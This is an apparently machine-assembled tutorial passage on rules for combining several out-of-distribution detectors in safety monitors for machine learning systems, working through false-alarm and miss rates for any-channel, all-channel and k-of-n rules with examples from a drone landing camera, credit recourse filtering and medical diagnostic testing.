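# Flagging out-of-distribution inputs with several detectors: any-channel rules, agreement rules, and the trade-off between false alarms and missed shifts

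## Channels, alarms and the two kinds of error

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data used to train a machine learning model. For example, the measured accuracy of a model that finds people in aerial photographs holds only for photographs similar to those it was trained on. In fog, at night or through a dirty lens, the model still returns an answer, often a confident one, and the answer alone may not show that it is worthless. Engineers therefore add a monitor that compares each input with the training data and determines whether the system may use the model's output.

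Most monitors measure several things, so they need a rule for combining the readings into one decision. A monitor can reject an input when any one reading looks odd, or only when several or all of them do. Rejecting on a single odd reading catches more bad inputs but also interrupts the system more often when nothing is wrong.

### A monitor with four channels

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe a camera system from the German Aerospace Center for landing air taxis. A neural network looks for people on the landing pad, and the landing must not begin if anyone is standing there. The team flew the system on a drone, with mannequins in place of people. A very dark or blurred image could cause the network to overlook someone, so a monitor computes four numbers from every frame. The team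 chose them after interviewing experts on machine perception:

- Brightness is the average grey value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A very low value suggests underexposure, a very high one overexposure.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour on the same scale. Haze lowers it.
- Entropy measures how widely the grey values spread. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, the entropy is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8 bits. It stands in for contrast, which has no standard measure.
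- Edge content is the share of pixels where a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes in grey value, gives a reading of 25 or more. Blur lowers it.

Each of these is a *channel*, meaning one measured quantity or one complete detector that can raise its own alarm. Channels can be far more elaborate, such as the activations in a middle layer of the network or the output of a second model. The simple ones are still in use, though. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies the same four to images of runways.

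To give the monitor something to compare inputs with, Torens and colleagues computed the four numbers for the training images, which gave them a distribution for each number. Images used this way are the *reference data*. An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the distribution that the reference data represent and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it does not. A *shift* is any change that makes inputs out-of-distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list causes such as a camera that starts to blur, a worn mounting that vibrates, and more rain or fog than the designers expected. They also distinguish being out-of-distribution from being outside the conditions the system was designed for. For example, a car developed for Europe is meant to handle rare European traffic signs but not Chinese ones,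 yet its training set may contain so few examples of a rare European sign that the model never learned it.

A channel's reading is a *score* if larger values mean the input is less like the reference data. Distance from the typical training brightness is a score, but raw brightness is not, because very dark and very bright images are both suspect. The usual procedure is to fix a *threshold* and raise an alarm when the score exceeds it (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*). Torens and colleagues set theirs by fitting a smooth curve (a beta distribution) to the training values and cutting off the thin tails.

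A monitor can make two kinds of error. It raises a *false alarm* when it rejects an in-distribution input, and the *false alarm rate* is the probability that it rejects such an input. It *misses a shift* when it accepts an out-of-distribution input. *Power* is the probability that the monitor rejects an out-of-distribution input of a given kind, so the probability of a miss for that kind is one minus the power. Power can differ greatly between kinds of input, even with the same detector and threshold. In *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) tested a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. At a false alarm rate of 10 percent, a single score computed from the network's outputs detected 96.9 percent of images from a collection of scenes but only 42.4 percent of images of house numbers.

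The terms "true positive" and "false positive" cause confusion because papers differ in which inputs they count as positives. Novello and colleagues count out-of-distribution inputs as positives, so a false alarm is a false positive. Magesh and colleagues warn that some earlier papers count in-distribution inputs as positives, so a "true positive rate" of 95 percent in those papers is a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

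Both kinds of error are distinct from mistakes by the model. The model may still give correct outputs in light fog, and it may miss a person in a clear image. Magesh and colleagues argue that a definition of out-of-distribution should involve the model as well as the input, because the purpose is to catch untrustworthy outputs.

After a rejection, the system uses its *fallback*, which means aborting the landing, handing over to a person or switching to a simpler function. *Availability* is the share of inputs or time for which the monitored function stays in use. Torens and colleagues describe their cutoff as a trade-off between performance and availability. Filtering out more images should improve the network's performance on the rest, but the system has no detection for the images it filters out.

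### From a score to a p-value

Scores from different channels have different units, so we can't tell directly whether an entropy of 0.6 is more unusual than an edge content of 0.1. Converting each score to a *p-value* puts them on one scale. The p-value is the probability that an in-distribution input would score at least as high as the input being tested, so a smaller p-value means a more unusual score.

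Computing it exactly would take full knowledge of the in-distribution scores, which nobody has. What people do have is a *calibration set*, a collection of in-distribution inputs that they kept out of training. With n calibration scores, the *conformal p-value* of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (1 + n).

Suppose there are 19 calibration images, and a new image has a brightness score of 0.31. If exactly one calibration image scores 0.31 or more, then p = (1 + 1)/20 = 0.10. If none does, then p = 1/20 = 0.05, the smallest value possible with 19 images.

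The formula works because of a symmetry. If the new image is in-distribution, its score and the 19 calibration scores are twenty draws from the same distribution, and the new one is as likely to land in any place of the ranking as in any other. It is the largest of the twenty with probability 1/20, and among the two largest with probability 2/20. In general, without ties, the p-value takes each of the values 1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), ..., 1 with equal probability, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. (They work with scores for which small values point to an outlier, so their inequality runs the other way.) It follows that for any level t

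P(p ≤ t) ≤ t for an in-distribution input.

Ties can only raise the p-value, so the inequality still holds. It requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The score function can be a black box, as long as it was not fitted on the calibration set.

The added 1 in the numerator counts the new image, and leaving it out would break the guarantee. An image that outscored all 19 others would then get a p-value of 0 and set off an alarm however strict the level, even though one ordinary image in twenty outscores the other 19.

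A channel raises its alarm when its p-value is at or below the *per-channel level*, the false alarm rate that the designer allows for that channel. At a level of 0.05, the brightness channel above alarms only when the new image outscores all 19 calibration images. A level of 0.01 would require at least 99 calibration images, because with fewer no p-value could be that low. The inequality also averages over all possible calibration sets, so the false alarm rate for a particular set can exceed the level.

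A p-value of 0.6 means only that the image's score on this channel was not unusual. It does not mean that the image has a 60 percent probability of being in-distribution, and Magesh and colleagues point out that a large p-value is no evidence for the in-distribution hypothesis.

### Any channel, all channels, or k of n

A hazy image might have p-values of 0.20 for brightness, 0.004 for saturation, 0.008 for entropy and 0.03 for edge content. At a per-channel significance level of 0.01, only saturation and entropy raise alarms. The monitor needs a rule for deciding whether to flag the image when only some channels alarm.

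The *any-channel rule* rejects an input if at least one channel alarms, so it rejects this image. The *all-channel rule* rejects only if every channel alarms, so it accepts the image. The *k-of-n rules* between them reject if at least k of the n channels alarm, so 2-of-4 rejects this image and 3-of-4 accepts it. The false alarm rate of the combined decision differs from the per-channel level. The *overall level* is the false alarm rate that the designer allows for the combined decision.

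One can state every one of these rules from the other side, as a condition for acceptance. If fewer than k channels alarm, then at least n − k + 1 of them pass. For four channels this gives:

| Rule | Rejects when | Accepts when |
|---|---|---|
| Any-channel (k = 1) | at least 1 alarms | all 4 pass |
| 2-of-4 | at least 2 alarm | at least 3 pass |
| 3-of-4 | at least 3 alarm | at least 2 pass |
| All-channel (k = 4) | all 4 alarm | at least 1 passes |

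The top row causes confusion because its rule can be worded in two ways. "Reject if any channel alarms" and "accept only if all channels pass" give the same verdict on every input. Saying that a monitor "requires all detectors to agree" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that all detectors must agree to accept an input, which is the any-channel rule, or that all must agree to reject it, which is the all-channel rule at the opposite end of the table.

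The same ambiguity appears in a recent paper by Ali (2026), *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*. It studies automated advice for people whom a model has turned down, for instance for credit, on which changes to their record would reverse the decision. A search for such changes can lead to combinations that hardly any real person has, so Ali filters the recommendations through three detectors. An isolation forest scores a record by how few random splits separate it from the others. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the record's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' are. The third detector uses the distance to the nearest neighbours. Each has its own conformal threshold at level 0.05, and a recommendation passes only if all three detectors accept it.

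Ali describes this as enforcing "simultaneous agreement" across the detectors. All three must agree to accept an input, so this is an any-channel rule with n = 3. A reader who took the phrase to mean agreement to reject would expect fewer false alarms than a single detector gives, but this rule gives at least as many. On real census records from the favourable class, the three detectors flagged 7.1, 4.4 and 6.4 percent. The filter rejects whatever any one of them rejects, so its false alarm rate on those records was at least 7.1 percent. Ali correctly claims the 5 percent level only for each detector individually and explicitly offers no joint guarantee.

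The credit data show how a single strict channel can dominate such a rule. The search found a recommendation in 92.4 percent of cases without a filter and in 31.8 percent with all three detectors. The local outlier factor alone would have left 89.2 percent and the isolation forest alone 33.8 percent, so the isolation forest caused nearly all of the loss. These figures should be read with caution, because in Ali's results 30 percent of the credit recommendations that passed the full filter still carry an isolation forest flag, which the rule as written should make impossible. Ali attributes this to a later evaluation against a reference threshold.

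### Two meanings of "conservative"

Statisticians and safety engineers both use "conservative" as praise, but they mean nearly opposite things by it. Bates and colleagues call a p-value conservative if small values come up no more often than they should on in-distribution inputs, that is, if P(p ≤ t) ≤ t, and "anticonservative" if they come up more often. A conservative test in this sense seldom raises a false alarm.

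Safety engineers call a rule conservative if it rejects doubtful inputs. Dario and colleagues cite a "precautionary principle" for their image monitor, which rejects corrupted pictures whether or not the network would have handled them correctly, and they accept a heavy loss of availability as a result. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists "Conservative Bias" among the attributes of good decision making in nuclear plants. Its *Safety Culture Common Language* (2014) describes a healthy safety culture as one that puts safety before production, schedule and cost.

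The word "conservative" is useless on its own for comparing rules, because statisticians and safety engineers use it differently. Here, a *statistically conservative* rule seldom raises false alarms, while a *safety-conservative* rule rejects inputs when in doubt. A monitor with its alarm switched off is as statistically conservative as possible, but no safety engineer would approve it. Adding a fifth channel to an any-channel rule, with the per-channel levels unchanged, makes the rule less statistically conservative and more safety-conservative.

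### One input or many

The rules above judge one input at a time. A test can also check whether a whole batch of inputs, or a stream over the last hour, still comes from the reference distribution. Suppose dust slowly gathers on the lens until every image is slightly duller than a typical reference image, but none is extreme enough to be flagged on its own. Twenty independent in-distribution images would all fall in the duller half of the reference distribution only about once in a million times, so a test on the batch would detect the shift.

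Even a low false alarm rate can produce frequent alarms when inputs arrive in a stream. The network of Torens and colleagues processes up to 15 frames a second. At that speed, a false alarm rate of 1 percent per frame produces one false alarm about every seven seconds on average, though the alarms would come in clumps because consecutive frames resemble each other.

The share of alarms that are false may be the more useful number for a person who has to review them. Bates and colleagues study how to control the expected value of this share, called the *false discovery rate*, and give the example of a bank whose staff must check each suspicious transaction by hand. The share can be high even when the false alarm rate is low. For example, if one input in a thousand is out-of-distribution, the power is 90 percent and the false alarm rate is 1 percent, then more than nine alarms in ten are false.

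Bates and colleagues apply one score to many inputs, and the resulting p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set. Magesh and colleagues instead apply many scores to one input, so the dependence comes from the input itself. Any-channel, all-channel and k-of-n rules also combine many scores on one input, and a correction that is valid for many inputs is not necessarily valid for them.

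### Why false alarms have a bound and missed shifts do not

The false alarm rate depends on a single distribution, that of the reference data. The calibration set is a sample from this distribution, which is sufficient for the conformal argument. The probability of a miss depends on the distribution of the out-of-distribution inputs, and the calibration set contains no information about it.

In general, even a clever rule cannot make up for this. If the runway camera is mounted upside down, its pictures are unlike anything in the training set, but turning a picture over doesn't change its average grey value, average saturation or entropy, and the Laplace filter finds the same edges in new places. All four scores keep their in-distribution values, so the monitor rejects these images exactly as often as ordinary ones, whatever the thresholds and the value of k. If the camera instead freezes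 on a frame that the monitor has accepted, every later image passes too, and the power is zero.

Magesh and colleagues state that no theoretical guarantee on power is available without prior information about the possible out-of-distribution inputs. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves several impossibility theorems about learning to detect such inputs. The paper also shows that some of the theorems' conditions may fail in practice, and gives conditions under which learning succeeds. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) finds that detection is often learnable in a weaker, "non-uniform" sense. Roughly, this means that the amount of data that suffices may vary with the problem, with no single limit that covers all problems. The result may help to explain why detectors do as well as they do, but it does not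 give the builder of a landing monitor a miss rate.

Designers can still measure detection by collecting or simulating the shifts they can think of, such as fog, blur or a foreign dataset, and counting how many the monitor catches. The result holds only for those shifts. To make such counts comparable, researchers usually fix the false alarm rate, at 10 percent in the experiments of Magesh and colleagues, and compare each detector's power at that rate.

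## Error rates of any-channel, all-channel and k-of-n rules

A calibration set lets us control how often a single channel raises a false alarm. The whole monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on the rule and on whether the channels tend to alarm on the same inputs. We start by assuming that the channels are *independent*, because this case is simple enough to work out by hand. Independence means that an alarm from the brightness channel on an in-distribution image doesn't change the chance of an alarm from the edge-content channel. Channels that measure the same image are rarely independent, and correlation can change the results a lot.

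### False alarms

Suppose that n independent channels each alarm with probability a on an in-distribution input. The any-channel rule accepts the input only if all n channels stay silent. Each stays silent with probability 1 − a, and for independent channels these probabilities multiply, so the overall false alarm rate is

1 − (1 − a)^n.

The all-channel rule rejects only when all n alarm at once, which happens with probability

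a^n.

For a k-of-n rule, take any particular group of j channels. The probability that exactly these alarm while the other n − j stay silent is a^j (1 − a)^(n−j), and there are C(n, j) = n!/(j!(n − j)!) such groups. The rule rejects when j is k or more, so its false alarm rate is

Σ C(n, j) a^j (1 − a)^(n−j), summed over j from k to n.

This sum is the upper tail of a binomial distribution. For a 2-of-4 rule with a = 0.05, it equals 6 × 0.05² × 0.95² + 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ = 0.014. Setting k to 1 or n gives the shorter any-channel and all-channel formulas, respectively.

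False alarm rates at a per-channel level of 5 percent:

| Rule | 1 channel | 4 channels | 10 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-channel | 5% | 18.5% | 40.1% |
| 2-of-n | – | 1.4% | 8.6% |
| All-channel | 5% | 1 in 160,000 | about 1 in 10 trillion |

An any-channel rule with ten channels, each set at the 5 percent level, would reject two ordinary inputs in five. Adding channels without tightening the thresholds therefore always reduces availability, even if the new channels are excellent detectors. Under an all-channel rule, adding channels lowers the false-alarm rate so quickly that false alarms practically disappear.

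### Missed shifts

To calculate miss rates, let b be each channel's power against a particular shift, such as fog. If the channels are also independent on foggy images, which is a separate assumption, the any-channel rule has a miss rate of (1 − b)^n, because it misses the fog only when every channel does. The all-channel rule misses it when at least one channel does, with probability 1 − b^n. A k-of-n rule misses it when fewer than k channels alarm, so its miss rate is the sum of C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n − j) over j from 0 to k − 1.

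Miss rates when each channel detects 60 percent of foggy images:

| Rule | 1 channel | 4 channels | 10 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-channel | 40% | 2.6% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-n | – | 17.9% | 0.17% |
| All-channel | 40% | 87.0% | 99.4% |

Channels usually differ in power. With powers b₁ to bₙ, the any-channel rule misses with probability (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)···(1 − bₙ) and the all-channel rule with probability 1 − b₁b₂···bₙ. The difference in power matters because some shifts leave most channels unchanged. If the landing camera begins to lose colour, saturation drops, but brightness, entropy and edge content are computed from grey values and can stay the same. Suppose the saturation channel detects the fault in 90 percent of images while the other three alarm at their usual 5 percent. The any-channel rule then misses 0.1 × 0.95³, or 8.6 percent, of faulty images. The all-channel rule detects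 0.9 × 0.05³, or about one faulty image in 9,000.

### Why equal thresholds tell us little

The rules must have the same order in both tables, because an input that sets off all four channels also sets off at least three, at least two and at least one. At fixed thresholds, the any-channel rule therefore rejects everything the all-channel rule rejects, and more. This holds for every dataset and every kind of dependence between channels, even if the channels are worthless.

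If an experiment compares the rules at equal thresholds, one rule may catch more shifts only because it rejects more images of every kind. Suppose the four channels are independent random number generators that each alarm 5 percent of the time, whatever the image. The any-channel rule then rejects 18.5 percent of foggy images, and the all-channel rule rejects almost none. The any-channel rule also rejects 18.5 percent of clear images, so its higher rate on foggy images doesn't show that it is better at finding fog.

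Combined rules, like single detectors, have to be compared at a fixed false alarm rate. This means adjusting the per-channel thresholds until every rule has the same overall rate. An any-channel rule then needs strict thresholds, while an all-channel rule can use very loose ones.

### Four channels at an overall level of 5 percent

This example uses four independent channels whose scores on in-distribution inputs follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each channel alarms when its score exceeds a threshold t. A shift adds a fixed amount d to a channel's score, so the channel alarms with probability Φ(d − t), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution below x.

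The per-channel level follows from setting each false alarm formula equal to 0.05:

- For the any-channel rule, 1 − (1 − a)⁴ = 0.05 gives a = 0.0127 and a threshold of 2.23.
- For 2-of-4, the binomial sum simplifies to 6a² − 8a³ + 3a⁴ = 0.05, which gives a = 0.0976 and a threshold of 1.30.
- For 3-of-4, 4a³ − 3a⁴ = 0.05 gives a = 0.249 and a threshold of 0.68.
- For the all-channel rule, a⁴ = 0.05 gives a = 0.473 and a threshold of 0.07.

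In the last of these monitors, each channel alarms on almost half of all ordinary inputs, because a score barely above average is enough to trigger it.

In Case A, one channel moves by 3 standard deviations. Under the any-channel rule, the probability that this channel does not flag the input is 1 − Φ(3 − 2.23) = 0.222, and the probability that none of the other three flags it is 0.9873³ = 0.962. The rule misses the shift only if both happen, which has probability 0.213, so it detects 78.7 percent of such shifts.

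Under 2-of-4, the affected channel alarms with probability 0.956, but detection usually also requires an alarm from at least one unaffected channel. The probability of that is 1 − 0.9024³ = 0.265, so both happen with probability 0.253. Cases where the affected channel doesn't alarm but at least two others do add 0.001, for a total of 25.5 percent. The all-channel rule requires false alarms from all three unaffected channels at once, so it detects 0.998 × 0.473³, or 10.6 percent, of shifts.

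In case B, all four channels move by 1.5. At the any-channel threshold, each channel alarms with probability Φ(1.5 − 2.23) = 0.231. The probability that none alarms is 0.769⁴ = 0.349, so the rule detects 65.1 percent of the shifted inputs. At the 2-of-4 threshold, each channel alarms with probability 0.581. The probability of no alarms is 0.419⁴ = 0.031 and the probability of exactly one is 4 × 0.581 × 0.419³ = 0.171, so the rule detects 79.8 percent. At the all-channel threshold, each channel alarms with probability 0.924, and the probability that all four alarm is 0.924⁴, so the rule detects 72.9 percent.

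The table adds 3-of-4 and an intermediate case in which two channels move by 2.12.

| Rule | Threshold | One channel by 3 | Two channels by 2.12 | Four channels by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-channel | 2.23 | 78.7% | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| 2-of-4 | 1.30 | 25.5% | 69.4% | 79.8% |
| 3-of-4 | 0.68 | 15.3% | 38.1% | 81.0% |
| All-channel | 0.07 | 10.6% | 21.5% | 72.9% |

All three shifts have the same Euclidean length, because √(3²), √(2 × 2.12²) and √(4 × 1.5²) all equal 3, and they differ only in how they are spread over the channels. The any-channel rule does better when the shift is concentrated in one channel, and rules that require some agreement do better when it is spread over all of them.

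At its worst, the any-channel rule falls 16 points below the best rule for that case, while the all-channel rule falls 68 points below. The any-channel rule is therefore the less risky of the two for designers who don't know which shifts to expect. Full agreement isn't the best choice even when every channel moves, because one channel out of four often reads low by chance and can block the rejection. The 3-of-4 rule does better because it can still reject when one channel reads low.

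In case A, the power of the all-channel rule can't exceed 0.473³, or 10.6 percent, however large the shift, because the three unaffected channels must also alarm by chance. For 2-of-4 the ceiling is 26.5 percent. The any-channel rule has no such ceiling, and if the affected channel moves by 5 instead of 3, its power is 99.7 percent. The exact percentages in the table depend on the bell curve, but these ceilings would be the same for any continuous distribution of scores, as long as the channels are independent.

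Magesh and colleagues examined which of 11 scores reacted to which foreign images, using one network trained on small photographs of objects. Ten of the scores came from five layers of the network, two from each. One of the two, the Mahalanobis score, measures how far a layer's activations lie from the typical activations for a class. In layers 2, 3 and 5, this score was useful against scenes and other natural images but was unlikely to react to house numbers. In layer 4, it was more useful against house numbers than against the rest. These shifts therefore fall somewhere between case A and case B, since several scores react to each dataset but the set of scores varies. A rule that required all 11 scores to react would probably do badly on every one of these datasets, whereas a k-of-n rule with a small k might do well.

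### The rejection regions in two dimensions

With two channels, we can draw the rules on a graph with one score on each axis, where in-distribution inputs form a round cloud centred on zero. At an overall level of 5 percent, the any-channel rule has a threshold of 1.95 on each axis. It rejects every input to the right of the vertical threshold line or above the horizontal one, and accepts those in the quarter of the plane below and to the left of the corner where the lines meet.

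The all-channel rule rejects a point only when both coordinates exceed 0.76. The all-channel and any-channel rejection regions each contain 5 percent of the cloud. The point (3, 0) falls only in the any-channel region, (1.5, 1.5) falls only in the all-channel region, and (2.5, 1) falls in both.

A shift moves the whole cloud of scores. If it raises only the score on the horizontal axis, the cloud soon crosses the any-channel threshold, but 78 percent of it stays below the all-channel region however large the shift is. If it raises both scores equally, the cloud's centre reaches the corner of the all-channel region after a distance of 1.07 and the corner of the any-channel region only after 2.76.

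A shift can also move two scores in opposite directions. Magesh and colleagues use the example of a shift that raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1 to show that a monitor that adds the scores cannot detect it. The any-channel rule rejects 17 percent of the shifted inputs, while the all-channel rule rejects only 2.3 percent, less than half its 5 percent false alarm rate. Statisticians call such a test biased, because it rejects some out-of-distribution inputs less often than ordinary ones. This could easily happen to an image monitor, for instance if haze washes out the colours of an unusually dark scene while bringing its brightness closer to the average.

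### Union-intersection and intersection-union tests

Statisticians studied both rules long before anyone monitored neural networks. Each rule suits a different *null hypothesis*, the claim that stands until the data contradict it.

The null hypothesis for an any-channel monitor is that the input is in-distribution. If that is true, the score on every channel, such as brightness or saturation, follows that channel's distribution for in-distribution inputs. The null hypothesis is therefore an intersection of smaller hypotheses, one per channel, and evidence against any one of them is evidence against the whole. Because the test rejects on the union of the individual rejection regions, statisticians call it a *union-intersection test*.

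The idea goes back to Roy (1953), who called it the "Type I method" in *On a Heuristic Method of Test Construction*. He applied it to problems with many measurements and found that in several of them it was easier to use on small samples than the standard likelihood ratio test and came with a lower bound on its power. Olkin and Tomsky (1981), in *A New Class of Multivariate Tests Based on the Union-Intersection Principle*, credit Roy with the idea under its modern name, the union-intersection principle.

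*Hypothesis Testing*, a chapter of Purdue University lecture notes, treats a two-sided test of whether an average equals some value as a union of two one-sided tests, one for "too high" and one for "too low". The brightness channel works the same way. Each side gets a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent, and the total is exactly 5 percent because no image is too dark and too bright at once. Separate channels can flag the same image, so their rates don't add up as exactly, but the individual tests still have to be stricter than the overall level. Another set of lecture notes, *Most Powerful Tests, Size of Union-Intersection and Intersection-Union Tests, p-Values* (2020), gives a practical reason for using such tests: after a rejection, one can look at the individual tests to find out why.

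The all-channel rule corresponds to an *intersection-union test*. Berger (1980) developed it in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* for a buyer of upholstery fabric that has to meet nine standards, including a breaking strength of 50 pounds, a tear strength of 6 pounds and a flammability test. The buyer's null hypothesis is that the fabric fails at least one standard, which is a union of nine hypotheses. Under Berger's procedure, the buyer tests each standard separately at level α and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

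The overall level is also α, with no correction for running nine tests. Suppose the fabric is unacceptable because it fails at least one standard, say tear strength. The buyer accepts it by mistake only if all nine tests come out favourably. This is no more probable than the tear-strength test alone coming out favourably, which has probability at most α.

The proof never multiplies probabilities, so the nine tests can depend on one another in any way. Berger considered this an advantage because a realistic joint model of nine such different measurements would be very hard to build. He also showed that under mild conditions the level α is exact and not just an upper limit. The buyer is most likely to accept a bad fabric when it only just fails one standard and easily meets the other eight. The fabric then almost certainly passes those eight tests, and the probability of wrongly accepting it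 approaches α. Stricter individual tests would only reject more good fabric. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) applies the same method to generic medicines, where the manufacturer has to show that the drug is practically equivalent to the original.

In a monitor, an all-channel rule likewise needs no correction when it tests one particular null hypothesis, "at least one channel is normal". If all four channels alarm at a per-channel level of 5 percent, the designer may reject that hypothesis at an overall level of 5 percent and conclude that every channel has shifted.

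The landing monitor, however, has to determine whether an input is in-distribution, which requires all four channels to be normal. This is a much narrower hypothesis than "at least one channel is normal". When the camera loses its colour, three channels are still normal, so a test of the broader hypothesis is correct in not raising an alarm, even though the image is out-of-distribution. The test's false-alarm guarantee still holds for in-distribution inputs, but the bound is very loose. With four independent channels at 5 percent each, the test raises a false alarm on one in 160,000 in-distribution inputs, when the designer was willing to accept one in 20.

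Leaving that allowance unused greatly reduces power. In case B above, where all four channels move by 1.5, the all-channel rule detects 3.8 percent of shifted inputs with a per-channel level of 5 percent, and 72.9 percent with a level of 47.3 percent. At the higher level, an alarm no longer supports the conclusion that every channel has shifted, but monitoring does not require that conclusion. Berger noted that Wilkinson had proposed a similar test in 1951 for a "very different situation", in which the tests are independent and each holds its level under the whole null hypothesis.

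Berger's fabric buyer resembles an any-channel monitor, because the buyer accepts the fabric only if it passes every test and so rejects it if any test fails. They differ in which error the level controls. Berger's α limits the probability of accepting bad fabric, which corresponds to missing a shift. This is possible because a standard such as 50 pounds marks where bad fabric begins, so the buyer can compute how often fabric at that standard would pass. A monitor has no such standard for out-of-distribution images in general, though engineers could define one for a specific hazard, such as fog of a stated density.

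Even people who know the field can mix up the names. In Berger and Senn's *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (2014), Berger corrects commenters who had credited him with the union-intersection method. He explains that individual tests of size α in that method give an overall test of size greater than α, so each test must be stricter.

### Combining medical tests

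Doctors who run several tests on one patient also have to choose how to combine the results. They call the any-channel rule *believe the positive*, because one positive result is enough for a diagnosis, and the all-channel rule *believe the negative*, because one negative result is enough to rule the disease out. Their term for power is *sensitivity*, and *specificity* is one minus the false alarm rate.

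*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) works through an example with a stool test for bowel cancer. In the data, 1,309 adults with symptoms took the test twice, and 10 had cancer. The first test was positive for 9 of the 10 patients with cancer and for 129 of the 1,299 without. The product formulas predict the combined rates on the assumption that the second test performs as well as the first and is independent of it. The counts from both tests give the observed rates.

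| Rule | Sensitivity, predicted | Sensitivity, observed | False positives, predicted | False positives, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | – | 90% | – | 9.9% |
| Believe the positive | 99% | 90% | 18.9% | 13.6% |
| Believe the negative | 81% | 80% | 1.0% | 4.8% |

The sensitivities are imprecise because there were only 10 cancers, so a single patient changes them by 10 points. The false-positive rates are more reliable because they are based on 1,299 people. They moved in the predicted directions but much less than predicted, because a repeat of the same test tends to err on the same people. Requiring two positives halved the false positives, whereas the formula that assumes independence predicted a reduction of nine tenths.

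Doctors also distinguish *parallel* testing, in which everyone takes all the tests, from *serial* testing, in which each result decides whether the next test is needed. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) shows that the error rates are the same either way. Believe-the-negative, for example, gives the same verdicts whether everyone takes the second test or only those who test positive on the first, but serial testing uses fewer tests. If nobody has the disease and the specificity is 95 percent, serial testing needs an average of 1.05 tests per person under believe-the-negative and 1.95 under believe-the-positive.

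A monitor can save computation in the same way when its channels need a lot of it, as a second neural network does. An all-channel monitor can stop as soon as one channel doesn't flag the input, while an any-channel monitor has to run every channel before it can accept the input. With the four-channel thresholds for an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the all-channel rule runs an average of 1.8 channels per in-distribution input and the any-channel rule runs 3.9.

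Böttcher and colleagues recommend serial believe-the-negative testing for rare diseases, because it uses few tests and a larger share of its positives are real. This advice may not carry over directly to monitors. The manufacturer has usually fixed the cutoffs of the tests a clinic buys, so the clinic has to compare the rules at equal thresholds, whereas the designer of a monitor can adjust the thresholds for each rule before comparing them.

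Medical testing also favors agreement rules more than shift detection does, because the tests in a panel usually look for the same disease. A sick patient is therefore likely to test positive on each of them, much as in case B. Three independent tests with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, combined by majority, reach 97.2 percent on both. A 2-of-3 monitor could match that only for a shift that all three channels detect equally well.

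Any k-of-n rule also counts every channel equally, which wastes information if some channels are much better than others. Böttcher and colleagues searched all 256 ways of turning three results into one diagnosis, using published figures for three rapid COVID-19 tests made by Abbott, Innova and Siemens. One of the efficient rules they found is positive if the Siemens test is positive or if both of the others are. Based on their median figures, and if the tests are independent, this rule has a sensitivity of 84.6 percent, compared with 79.1 percent for a simple majority. Both rules have a false positive rate of 0.003 percent.

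The advantage depends on the Siemens test having no false positives, which was its median result, but the confidence interval for its specificity went down to 98 percent. At that specificity, the mixed rule would have a false positive rate of 2 percent, compared with 0.03 percent for the majority rule. When a channel can reject an input alone, all of its false alarms become false alarms of the system, so a large calibration set is most important for estimating that channel's false alarm rate.

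## When channels are correlated

The formulas for independent channels do not hold when channels tend to alarm on the same inputs. A plain concrete landing pad, for example, has few edges and few shades of grey, so it lowers both edge content and entropy. If one of these channels raises a false alarm over the concrete, the other probably will too.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

A designer who knows nothing about the dependence between channels can still put limits on the combined false alarm rate. Suppose channel i alarms on a share aᵢ of in-distribution inputs. For the any-channel rule,

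largest aᵢ ≤ false alarm rate ≤ a₁ + a₂ + ... + aₙ.

The any-channel rule's rejection rate is at least the alarm rate of its most alarm-prone channel, because the rule rejects every input on which that channel alarms. It is at most the sum of the channels' alarm rates, because the sum counts every rejected input at least once and counts an input with three alarms three times.

For the all-channel rule,

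a₁ + a₂ + ... + aₙ − (n − 1) ≤ false alarm rate ≤ smallest aᵢ,

and the lower limit is zero if the left-hand side is negative. The rule can't reject more often than its quietest channel alarms. It accepts an input when at least one channel stays silent, and the shares of silent inputs, 1 − aᵢ, add up to n − (a₁ + ... + aₙ). The rule therefore accepts at most that share and rejects at least the remainder.

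The rejection rate of a k-of-n rule has an upper limit too. Four channels that each flag 5 percent of inputs raise an average of 0.2 alarms per input, however they depend on each other. A 2-of-4 rule needs at least two alarms to reject an input, so it can reject at most 10 percent of inputs. In general, the limit is the sum of the per-channel rates divided by k.

False alarm rates for four channels at a per-channel level of 5 percent:

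| Rule | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-channel | 5% | 18.5% | 20% |
| 2-of-4 | 0% | 1.4% | 10% |
| All-channel | 0% | 1 in 160,000 | 5% |

Dependence between channels can add at most 1.5 points to the any-channel rule's false-alarm rate, because independence is already close to the worst case for that rule. Independence is close to the best case for the all-channel rule, so dependence can make its false alarms up to 8,000 times as frequent. The all-channel rule reaches this limit when the four channels are in effect copies of one detector.

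### Two channels with normal scores

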